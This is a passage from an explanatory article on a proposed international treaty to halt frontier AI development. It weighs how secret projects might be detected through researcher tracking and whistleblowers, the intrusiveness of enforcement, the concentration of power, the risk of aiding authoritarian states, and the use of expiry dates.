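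The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit enough of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. The treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they worked. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

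Advocates also hope that some of the people working on a secret project would report it. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer asylum to them and their families. Someone working on superintelligence would have an unusually strong reason to speak up, because the project might kill them too. But it took about 15 years for a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and by the estimates above, a hidden AI project could catch up much sooner.

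Carlsmith adds that a government that assumes its rivals will cheat can bring about the race it fears.

These arguments are fairly convincing against a secret project with tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers, but much weaker against a small team working on algorithms in a country that punishes people for talking to foreigners.

### The dangers of enforcement

Carlsmith supports building the ability to halt AI development but worries about how intrusive enforcement would have to be. Counting chips is relatively unintrusive, but he thinks that to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing illegal research, governments would need a surveillance system that was "extremely scary in itself".

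He also thinks it would be hard to resume development safely, because there is no neutral international regulator. The United States would expect Chinese officials on a joint safety board to send American secrets home, and China would expect the same of the Americans. Leaked methods could also help hidden projects, which would shorten how long the halt could safely last. Countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything or merging their work into a single project, but a single project would concentrate a lot of power.

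The MIRI treaty would concentrate power differently. Its executive council, which would start with two governments, could amend the agreement by consensus and so change the rules for every other member. Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack on an AI project as an act of aggression. A country whose data centre was bombed might still consider it one, especially if the country had nuclear weapons.

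Critics also fear that a halt would help authoritarian countries. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Democracies could lose that lead if they obeyed the treaty and China cheated, or if safety reviews gave China access to their methods. An authoritarian government might also hide a project more easily, because its journalists and courts are less free to expose one. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this trade-off exists. He says a halt could in principle keep every country at its current level, but he expects that many actual halts would reduce or eliminate the leader's advantage.

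Scher and colleagues reply that continuing the race carries a much greater risk of dictatorship, because whoever controlled superintelligence might have power that nobody could challenge. They argue that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict exports and conduct extensive surveillance, and that the treaty could limit how members used their new powers. Even so, Barnett and Scher give the halt a medium rating for this danger, no better than light regulation of private companies.

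Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would make abuse less likely to become permanent, but Finke points out that developers who were confident that governments wouldn't renew the halt could spend its last years preparing to start again at full speed.
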